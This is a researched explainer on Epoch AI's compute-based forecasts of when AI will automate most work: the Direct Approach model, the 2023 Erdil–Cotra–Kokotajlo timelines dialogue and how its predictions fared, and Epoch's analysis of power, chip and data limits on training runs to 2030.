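# Epoch AI's forecasts and its researchers' views on when AI will automate most work

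## Epoch's compute trends and its first dated forecast, 2022–2023

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing power, money and data going into artificial intelligence, and uses the trends to forecast what AI will be able to do. According to its *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers gathering figures on machine-learning models. Seven founders turned it into an organisation in April 2022: Jaime Sevilla (its director), Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. In *Announcing Epoch*, they committed to clarifying when and how "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave Epoch an early grant of $1.96 million, according to Epoch's *2022 impact report*. The same funder, now called Coefficient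 Giving, gave $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch's *Our funding*. Epoch also sells research to AI companies and governments, though Sevilla says in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it takes no side on AI policy.

### From "when?" to "how much compute?"

Much of Epoch AI's work relies on its database of AI models. In late November 2026, the database contained 3,731 models, with their developers, dates, sizes, training data and hardware. For 1,429 of them (38%), it also included training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

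Where developers do not publish that figure, Epoch's staff estimate it, usually in one of two ways. The first uses the size of the model and its training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of text. Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The second method uses chip time. Llama 2 70B took 1.72 million chip-hours on processors that can do 312 trillion operations a second, and at 40% of that speed the total is 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. These two estimates are close, but many entries are much rougher. In Epoch AI's *AI models*, a figure labelled "confident" may be off by a factor of 3, a "likely" one by 10 and a "speculative" one by 30.

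The database grew out of a paper by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which assembled 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with improvements in computer chips. After that it doubled about every six months. From late 2015 a separate group of very large models appeared, starting with the Go-playing system AlphaGo, and their compute doubled about every ten months. The ten-month estimate rests on fewer than 20 models, and Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that the apparent slowdown might be noise. An earlier OpenAI analysis of only 15 systems had found a doubling time of 3.4 months, so the estimate depends on which systems are included.

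That regularity makes compute attractive to forecasters. It is hard to predict directly when AI will automate science. But if larger training runs yield measurably better models, forecasters can split the problem into two questions that data can inform: how much compute would it take to train a system that can automate science, and when will somebody be able to afford it?

Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which adjusts a training run's compute for the efficiency of its methods. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP whose methods are ten times as efficient as those of 2023 counts as 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 terms. Forecasters also need a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data.

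The difficult part is estimating how much computation is required. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", the most influential forecast of this type, used the human brain and the processes that produced it as a guide to how much computation a comparable machine would need. The report combined six such anchors, and the resulting range spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) objected to that breadth and to the lack of intermediate predictions that anyone could check. Their alternative, which Epoch calls the Direct Approach, estimates the requirement from the measured performance of language models instead of from the brain.

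### The Direct Approach

The starting point is a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 after training more than 400 language models. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token of real text, on average. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. Barnett and Besiroglu interpret E as the unpredictability of human writing, which no model could remove.

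So the loss above E measures how far the model's idea of text differs from the real thing, and there is an exact sense in which it also measures how easily someone could catch the model out. Imagine an ideal judge who knows the probability that a human writer, and the model, would give to every possible next token. The judge receives a text from one of the two and begins at even odds. Each token tips the odds a little, and the average shift per token, on a logarithmic scale, equals the excess loss. To be 90% certain the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. If the excess loss is 0.02, the judge needs about 110 tokens. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* draws out the consequence: halve the excess and the machine's text survives twice as long. (Since each word depends on the ones before it, the derivation also assumes that the statistics of language stay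 stable over a long text. Barnett and Besiroglu know that this is false and use it as an approximation.)

Human experts are worse at this than an ideal judge, so the model multiplies the number of tokens the ideal judge needs by a constant slowdown factor. With a factor of 50, the 110 tokens become 5,500. A slower judge makes the machine's task easier, which lowers the compute requirement.

The last choice is how long the model's text must remain indistinguishable from human writing. Barnett and Besiroglu use the length of a scientific paper, because they think software that could automate science would very likely be transformative. The average paper is 8.4 pages, or about 5,600 tokens.

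For example, suppose the requirement is that an expert needs 5,600 tokens to reach 90% certainty, and that experts are 53 times slower than the ideal judge, 53 being the median answer in a poll of Epoch's staff. The ideal judge then needs 5,600/53, or about 106 tokens, so the excess loss can be at most 2.2/106, or 0.021. Epoch AI's page for its interactive version of the model lists A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Compute is 6ND, and the least compute that brings the sum of the two shrinking terms down to 0.021 is reached when a little more compute would help equally whether it went to size or data. That gives a model of about 19 trillion parameters trained on about 19 quadrillion tokens, which takes roughly 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The largest training runs of early 2023 used around 10²⁵.

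The figure is uncertain. The formula in the original paper also allows for the judge being wrong one time in ten, which raises the answer to about 9 × 10³⁰. DeepMind's paper gives A = 406.4, but Epoch's page prints 306, and correcting that alone would give about 5 × 10³⁰. Both changes are small compared with the effect of text length. The required compute rises with roughly the 6.5th power of the length, so a text ten times as long needs about three million times the compute.

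Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound. A system can excel at a task without resembling a person who does it (strong Go programs play moves that no human would), and some routes to automated science may need less compute than imitating scientists' prose. The bound is "soft" because it depends on the scaling law and the chosen values being right. An outside assessment, *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), describes the output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound and recommends listing its assumptions more clearly. Epoch later added a crude adjustment that shrinks each compute requirement's distance from 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths of its original size, so that 10³² becomes 10³⁰. It also lowers the probability of requirements near 10²⁵, since runs of that size had not produced transformative AI.

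### Turning the requirement into dates

To forecast a year, the model projects spending, hardware and algorithms forward from 2023. Spending on the largest training run starts at $61 million and grows by 146% to 246% a year, up to a fixed share of gross world product, the yearly output of the world economy. Hardware improves from a starting point of about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Algorithms become about 2.5 times (0.4 orders of magnitude) more efficient each year, with an adjustment because that rate comes from image recognition. Multiplying the three gives the effective compute available each year. The simulation draws every input at random many times and counts how often the available compute has passed the requirement by a given year.

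A rough calculation starts with $61 million, which buys about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. Epoch's poll put the necessary length of text between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with a middle value near 21,000, well above the length of one paper. At that middle value, the example above needs about 10³⁴ FLOP, which the five-sevenths rule cuts to about 3 × 10³¹. That is a little over a million times what $61 million buys. At their central rates, growth in spending and better algorithms together multiply effective compute by more than seven each year, so the gap closes in about seven years, or around 2030, without counting any gain in hardware.

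Epoch put its interactive model online in May 2023, and the published medians have changed since then. Rose Hadshar, writing that year with the Forecasting Research Institute, ran the model on its default inputs and got a median of 2036. In May 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* gave 2033. The model's page now gives a median of 2029, with a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and an 85% chance by 2050. In a tenth of the simulations, transformative AI has not arrived by 2084.

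Epoch's change log covers part of this. In July 2023 Epoch replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with the image-recognition estimate and added the allowance for the upper bound. In October 2023 it raised the rates of algorithmic progress and spending growth. Spending growth had been between 34% and 91% a year in the version Hadshar used. In January 2024 Epoch stopped assuming that transformative AI would arrive within the century. The last entry, from March 2024, is only about switching off the interactive controls, so there is no reason in the log for the move from 2033 to 2029. The technical appendix on the same page still has the old rate of spending growth.

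Epoch's researchers presented these dates as what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, not as their considered opinion. Barnett and Besiroglu called their estimate of the requirement "highly speculative".

### How well the premises hold

The forecast assumes that a machine is competent if its text can't be distinguished from a human's. There is a good argument for this. If a machine's papers contained errors that real papers lack, an expert could use those errors to identify the machine, so if no expert can, the papers have no such errors. But this holds only if the judge misses nothing. In the worked example, the ideal judge identifies the machine after 106 tokens, or a few sentences, and the text passes only because people are assumed to be 53 times slower. The flaws the ideal judge detects are still in the paper, and some of them may be scientific.

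Excess loss is also an average over all tokens, so one wrong number in a table of results adds almost nothing to it, even though that error can make the paper worthless. And a paper records work that mostly happened in a laboratory or in the field. A model could learn to write like someone who has run an experiment long before anything could run the experiment for it. These objections don't refute the premise for programming or mathematics, where the text is most of the work, but for science as a whole they make the "upper bound" less certain than the term suggests.

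The scaling law is better supported within its range. But DeepMind fitted it to models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens of internet text, with no separate test on scientific writing. The worked example needs a model about 1,200 times larger than any of those and nearly 40,000 times as much text. *Skaling* (2026), a later study of such formulas, reports that on one full set of training runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. When the formula was fitted to a sparser set, the error far outside was about four times as large.

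The scaling law itself also contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a graph in DeepMind's paper, refitted the formula, and found that the published constants did not match the data. DeepMind's fitting procedure had stopped too early, as DeepMind's researchers confirmed, and rounding in the published text added to the error. With the refitted constants, the worked example needs about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some forty times less. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch, also had doubts about compute-based timelines in general.

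*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's advice to increase model size and data in equal proportion was robust despite the error. A dated forecast requires more precision from the scaling law than that advice does. The refit puts the floor E at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, compared with DeepMind's 1.69. The worked example depends on an excess of 0.021 above that floor, which is smaller than the standard error. The formula calculates the excess from its other terms, without using E, but a fit that uncertain about the floor cannot be trusted very far on values just above it.

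Some inputs came from polling Epoch's own staff, including the slowdown factor, for which the 15th percentile was about 10 and the 85th about 290. Under the scaling law, that range alone changes the compute requirement by nearly ten orders of magnitude. To narrow it, Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers would uncover a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it. Researchers would then compare them with the ideal judge. The approach's main advantage over biological anchors was that it is testable in principle, but Epoch still says on its page that reliable data are lacking, so the slowdown factor remains a guess.

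Convergence Analysis used a separate notebook version of the model, which starts from a later median. It varied the polled inputs one at a time and also tried the refitted law. Hadshar instead changed the inputs for spending and algorithmic progress.

| Change to the inputs | Median before | Median after | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts 5–100 times slower than the ideal judge, in place of 6.6–433 | 2033 | 2039 | Convergence Analysis |
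| Experts only 2–5 times slower | 2033 | 2076 | Convergence Analysis |
| Text must hold up for ten times as long | 2033 | 2057 | Convergence Analysis |
| Refitted scaling law (notebook version) | 2054 | 2044 | Convergence Analysis |
| Spending and algorithms as tournament superforecasters expected | 2036 | 2065 | Hadshar |
| Spending and algorithms as tournament experts expected | 2036 | 2052 | Hadshar |

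The last two rows come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, in which 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, and 89 experts debated catastrophic risks for four months and gave probabilities. Both groups expected spending on the largest training run to grow slowly, by 6% to 11% a year according to the superforecasters and 6% to 20% according to the experts. Hadshar found that this difference from Epoch's inputs mattered more than any other. These growth forecasts now look too low. According to figures in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic alone spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although this covers all its computing and not one training run.

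Even with these cautious inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 on the superforecasters' numbers and 65% on the experts'. When the organisers asked the two groups directly, the superforecasters' answer was 3.75% and the experts' was 16%. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The direct question asked about a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15% over its previous peak, whereas in the model, transformative AI arrives as soon as a large enough training run is affordable. A forecaster could accept every input and still think that the trained system would fall short, or that companies would take decades to put it to work. Higher spending figures would bring the model's dates forward without resolving either doubt.

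## The 2023 dialogue on automating remote work, and how its predictions fared

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch, doubted that enough computing power would produce a system able to do people's jobs. He defended that doubt in *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written dialogue in November 2023 with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who wrote the biological anchors report, and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI. The moderator, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, asked in what year AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (roughly 2027), Cotra's was 13 (2036) and Erdil's was 40 (2063).

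The question is when AI could do the jobs, even if employers have not yet switched to it. Erdil expected a further lag after that, and thought that even perfect digital copies of a productive worker would take a few years, and perhaps a decade, to transform the economy.

### Where the forty years came from

Cotra and Kokotajlo both relied on compute-based models, including Tom Davidson's takeoff model. Like the Direct Approach, it starts from the effective compute that would suffice for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task) and projects when developers will have it. Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI short of AGI does part of the work of AI research, so algorithms improve sooner, effective compute grows faster, and the next system does more of the research. Suppose AGI requires 10,000 times today's effective compute, which grows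 tenfold a year. Without feedback, developers reach the requirement in four years. If AI raises growth to a hundredfold a year once effective compute is 100 times today's, they reach it in three.

Erdil took this model seriously. He gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would look back and judge that it had captured all or most of what mattered, which he considered a lot of trust to place in one class of models. Had he been certain of it, his answer would have been about the same as Cotra's. But if the model was missing something important, he saw no other clear route to AGI, and for a technology that is possible in principle but that nobody has a plan for, he assumed a long wait. He put the chance of more than 75 years at one third, and of more than 175 years at one fifth. (It is unclear whether he was counting from 2023 or 2030, which matters little at that distance.)

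If the compute-based models are right, automation almost certainly comes within 75 years, so nearly all of Erdil's one-in-three chance of a longer wait comes from the half of his forecast in which they are wrong. In that half, the chance of a longer wait is about two in three. His 40-year median falls between a forecast much like Cotra's and one that extends far into the next century, and he did not consider it representative of what he expected.

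Kokotajlo asked why it should take another 30 years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300. Erdil answered that he was relying on intuition to give the betting odds he would accept. Cotra objected that he underrated the compute-based view, since the people who had come closest to predicting when AI would get interesting had all reasoned from computing power. She cited the roboticist Hans Moravec. As Erdil understood it, Moravec had predicted in 1988 that machines would match the brain by about 2010. If they did so around 2037, as Cotra then expected, it would have taken more than twice as long as Moravec thought.

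### What they disputed

Cotra and Erdil both thought Kokotajlo's timetable allowed too little time for setbacks. Erdil allowed for unforeseen delays by multiplying the whole forecast, whereas Kokotajlo would add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps and forget what can go wrong between them. He thought extending a measured trend was different, since nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to allow for mishaps. He had also already made some allowance, since he could picture AGI in 2025 and had doubled the wait to get 2027. His argument works for computing power, which follows a measured trend, but is weaker for the step from computing power to competent work, because in 2023 nobody had a trend line for how well AI did whole jobs.

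They also disagreed about whether AI would have to learn as people do. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah but can run companies, whereas GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, was much worse at picking up an unfamiliar task. Erdil, who had seen reports that GPT-4 could not play tic-tac-toe, expected that in ten years AI systems would still be excellent at some things and strangely incompetent at others. Cotra leaned towards thinking that the weakness would last, but denied that it would stop AI from speeding up AI research. She argued that a model trained on huge amounts of code could be a superb engineer, much as grizzly bears are born with an instinct for catching salmon. But she expected the lack of flexibility to cause many small problems that would take larger models or more tinkering to fix. Kokotajlo thought agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) would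 get by if they could notice their errors and recover.

In programming, direct training has worked. Wiblin recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that most people found AI agents too unreliable to use in October 2025, but by December programmers were leaving them to do significant projects alone. He saw no progress on learning from experience in that time. He credits the improvement to more data, more compute and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the result. Much remote work has no such check, and Wiblin reports that models still struggle with messy tasks such as running a business. So Erdil's obstacle has not mattered much for software, but it may still matter for the other jobs in the 99%.

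Erdil agreed in 2023 that he would move substantially towards the others' views if a system trained on some genres of video game became decent at an entirely new genre within about an hour. He and Kokotajlo debated again three years later. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games. That would come close to meeting his 2023 test, but beating a game does not show how quickly the system learned it.

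The participants also disagreed about how much AI engineers would help if computing power was the main shortage. Habryka had the impression that most recent progress had come from more compute, which engineers cannot supply. Kokotajlo credited better algorithms with about half of that progress and guessed that AI engineers could make his own team about ten times faster. He thought this would be enough for a software-only singularity, in which AI doing AI research rapidly accelerates progress without matching growth in chips. Cotra considered a tenfold speedup a very high bar. She expected the first systems that looked like engineers to give a smaller boost until the labs had reorganised their work around them.

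The timing mattered because in 2023 a lab could still scale up quickly by spending more. Cotra expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, after which further growth would have to wait for new data centres and chip factories. She gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace 99% of remote workers before this slowdown. Kokotajlo thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive before it.

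METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has since studied this inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November 2026 report, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. That is a large effect, but far from tenfold. Anthropic's computing budget was also growing quickly, so the figure does not show what would happen with a fixed supply of chips. Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagree about that. In Patel's interview, Erdil gives a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

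### Kokotajlo's six stages

To make the disagreement easier to check, Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage path to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). For each stage, all three gave their own probability of AGI by 2027, assuming events had followed the scenario up to that point.

| Stage and scenario date | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 50% | 20% | 6% |
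| 1, early 2024 | A model better than GPT-4 can read screens and operate a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2, third quarter of 2024 | Its developer trains it as a general assistant, which becomes a sensation like ChatGPT | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3, early 2025 | A bigger model plays board games and some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4, third quarter of 2025 | Millions treat AI as a coworker; researchers at AI labs are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
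| 5, early 2026 | AI does nearly all of the research at its own developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6, third quarter of 2026 | Superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil jumped from 30% to 95% because of how he read stage five. Kokotajlo had written that the AI was "basically doing all the work by itself", and Erdil took this to mean that it could run an AI lab, which he thought would almost certainly make it AGI already. Cotra pointed out that the AI might be doing only the research, with people managing it. Erdil replied that in that case he would be far below 95% and might not move from 30% at all, so he never agreed that automated research would quickly lead to everything else.

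Events fell behind the scenario early on. It predicted a sensational assistant in the third quarter of 2024, but by Wiblin's account agents took off only in December 2025, more than a year late. Stage four is harder to date. Agents had reached millions of people by mid-2026, and METR's finding of doubled progress is, if anything, stronger than doubled researcher productivity, since faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run. In a later comment on the dialogue, Kokotajlo placed the world at roughly stage four, a few months behind schedule.

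The last two stages did not happen on time. AI was not doing nearly all of any lab's research in early 2026, and no superintelligence appeared in the third quarter. Kokotajlo had explained in early 2025 that the scenario was a thought experiment set about a year earlier than his actual median, so the miss counts against him less than it seems to. His four-year median for remote work runs to November 2027. The percentages in the table don't apply to the present, because all three gave them assuming each stage would arrive on time.

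### Erdil's median world

Erdil's own middle forecast was that training runs would reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP in perhaps 5 to 10 years, after which shortages would make further growth hard. AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, within five years. In ten years, individual labs might earn on the order of $30 billion a year, and AI would resemble today's technology industry, "valuable but not economically transformative".

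In January 2026, Cotra noted that AI models had reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad, less than two years after the dialogue, although all of them failed the sixth problem, usually the hardest. Revenue was even further ahead of the forecast. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026 was $47 billion (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve). Even with no growth after May, the company would earn about $31 billion in the last eight months of 2026, so Erdil's ten-year figure came true in about three years. His range for training runs begins in late 2028, so it cannot be graded yet.

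Both early successes are weak evidence on the main question. Olympiad problems are short and self-contained, unlike jobs. Revenue is better evidence because it shows that customers find AI useful, but a company can earn tens of billions of dollars by making programmers faster without replacing any of them. Erdil drew the same distinction in early 2025, when he shortened his median from 40 years to 30. He wrote that progress in mathematics and revenue growth had been two or three times faster than he expected, but that progress in staying coherent over long tasks and acting independently was still "fairly on trend".

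That second kind of progress has since sped up too, at least in software. Erdil had predicted that the systems of 2030 might still lose coherence over long chains of thought or fail to debug complex code. METR measures this with the "time horizon", which is how long an expert would need for the tasks a model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, up from about 5 hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 12-hour estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Still, the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

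Automating 99% of jobs would require much more reliability than that. Wiblin reports a METR rule of thumb that a model with a 50% success rate on a group of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks the model sometimes completes, but an employer replacing all its staff would also need the ones it never completes. METR's tasks are also clearly specified software problems, which are what AI does best.

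Epoch examined the overall pace of AI progress in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (April 2026). Its Capabilities Index combines about 40 benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into a single score. Using Epoch's data, Wiblin reports that the index rose at a steady rate from 2022 to 2024 and has risen two to three times faster since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models arrived. Other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration. Erdil's median scenario had software progress slowing along with growth in computing, so the acceleration counts against his forecast more directly than the medal does. But a system can do well on the index's benchmarks and still do a job badly.

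A better test came up in the comments under the dialogue. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who does not write code, had a list of machine-learning experiments he could not run without engineers. The test is when AI assistants will be able to replace the engineers, writing and debugging the code while he designs the experiments and interprets the results. He thought this would probably happen within four years. By Kokotajlo's account, Erdil thought it would probably not happen within 15, and each would move towards the other's view if the first four years, which end in late 2027, went against him. The test covers the kind of open-ended engineering that their disagreement about AI research depends on, but Erdil could lose it and still be right about most remote jobs.

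### Revised dates

By early 2025, Cotra had shortened her forecast. Her new view was close to that of another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecast was about 7 years, the geometric mean of her old median of 13 and Kokotajlo's 4. AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on programming tasks that take people a few hours. She had also expected an agent that could book flights and shop well enough for her to use it, but none existed. In January 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI could take over nearly all AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance of AI that outdoes the top human expert in every field. By March she considered her software forecasts for the year much too conservative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, written that November, Cotra (2026) says that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings would bring superintelligence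 within a year.

Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier again. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. He then expected an "automated coder", AI that a lab would rather keep than all its human programmers, in late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a lab's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance, depending on the author, that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That milestone is close to the 2023 question but harder, because it requires AI to beat top experts at virtually everything. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately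 slows development.

METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the November change. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of that size. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), whose takeoff model the three had argued over, says the same report moved him strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research and moderately towards expecting an accelerating feedback loop afterwards. These revisions all depend heavily on one estimate for one company, and that estimate has a wide range, so they are not independent of one another.

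Erdil's timelines have also shortened considerably. In November 2026, Patel gave Erdil's median for full automation as 2040, about 15 years earlier than Erdil's early-2025 answer for remote work alone and more than two decades earlier than his 2023 answer.

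## Whether computing can keep growing to 2030, and how much work it would automate

In 2023 Erdil expected shortages to slow the growth of training runs once they reached somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ FLOP. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), Epoch AI examined the likely shortages one at a time. The largest runs then used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and were growing roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and as large an increase as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

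Epoch concluded that a run of that size would probably be technically feasible by 2030. It mostly didn't address whether anyone would pay for one, although it estimated that the necessary chips and buildings would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Four limits on a training run

The table gives Epoch's ranges for 2030. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of the time.

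| Limit | What one run might have by 2030 | Largest run this allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, at one site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | Up to about nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

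Epoch expected power to run short first, and chips second. Its power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP takes 5,000 times as much compute, but three changes reduce the power it needs. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030. Calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would double the efficiency again, and runs would last three times as long, which spreads the work out. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

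For comparison, a large aluminium smelter, one of the most power-intensive types of industrial plant, draws about 1 GW. The estimate also depends heavily on training runs getting longer. Llama's training took 72 days, so Epoch was assuming runs of about seven months. If runs stayed at 72 days, the same calculation would give 17 GW.

Epoch expected US data centres to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW going to ordinary internet and cloud services. That leaves 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held a third of it and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 GW, only slightly more than it needs. New supply can be slow to arrive because transmission lines typically take ten years to build, though a gas or solar plant takes less than two.

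Data was the most uncertain limit. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, about 30 times the largest training set known in 2024. That much data would suit a model 30 times larger, and training it would take 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That falls short of the target, so Epoch also counted images and video, using very rough guesses about how much text they are equivalent to. Epoch left out text written by AI.

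Latency matters only for still larger runs. A model learns from one batch of data at a time and must finish adjusting its parameters before it starts the next. Each batch takes a minimum time that extra chips cannot shorten, because signals must travel between chips and through the model's layers. Larger batches shorten training only up to a point.

### What has happened since

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, extended the same trends. Epoch expected the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. It was also more confident about data, because developers had begun to use computing power to generate training material for reasoning models.

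In the 2025 report, the amount of computing used in a single training run grows four- to fivefold a year, while the world's total stock of leading AI chips grows 2.3-fold. Runs can grow faster than the stock because each one used only about 2.5% of it. But at those rates, a single run would need every AI chip in the world within five to seven years, unless runs also became longer or more efficient.

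Total capacity is ahead of the pace the 2024 study required. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026), the world's AI chips drew more than 10 GW. The 2024 study estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents, or 100 million worldwide if one company could get a fifth of them. If capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, it would pass 100 million in 2028. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

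Individual sites are growing faster. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was between 80,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. By mid-2026 the largest was a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 GW of power, and cost $35 billion. If the doubling continued, one site could hold the 20 million chips by about 2029.

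Evidence on training runs is weaker, because developers often keep their compute secret. As of mid-2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still the one for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run grew fourfold a year from that level starting in mid-2026, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2030, so the 2024 projection is still achievable but leaves no room for delay.

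Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) later forecast that the largest single training runs would each draw 4–16 GW by 2030, and that all AI worldwide would draw more than 100 GW. The upper end for a single run is higher than Epoch's 2024 figure, partly because Epoch no longer expected runs to keep getting longer so quickly. Developers who want results within a few months need to use more chips at once, which takes more power. The forecast covers demand, and Epoch did not model whether suppliers could meet it.

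In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that growth in computing could slow because investors would want to see returns from each expansion before funding the next, and because each expansion would take longer to build than the last. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about six months, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, though elsewhere in the essay the figure is eight months. On that basis, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. The slowdown would mainly affect a company's total stock of chips. Training runs could keep growing fivefold annually for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of those chips.

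Epoch AI sees some signs of such a slowdown in chip sales since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. Money and the need for chips to serve customers may be tighter constraints. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so further growth would depend on savings or outside finance. Chips used for training cannot serve paying customers at the same time, and in May Epoch AI had estimated that demand for running AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them.

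### GATE: from computing power to economic growth

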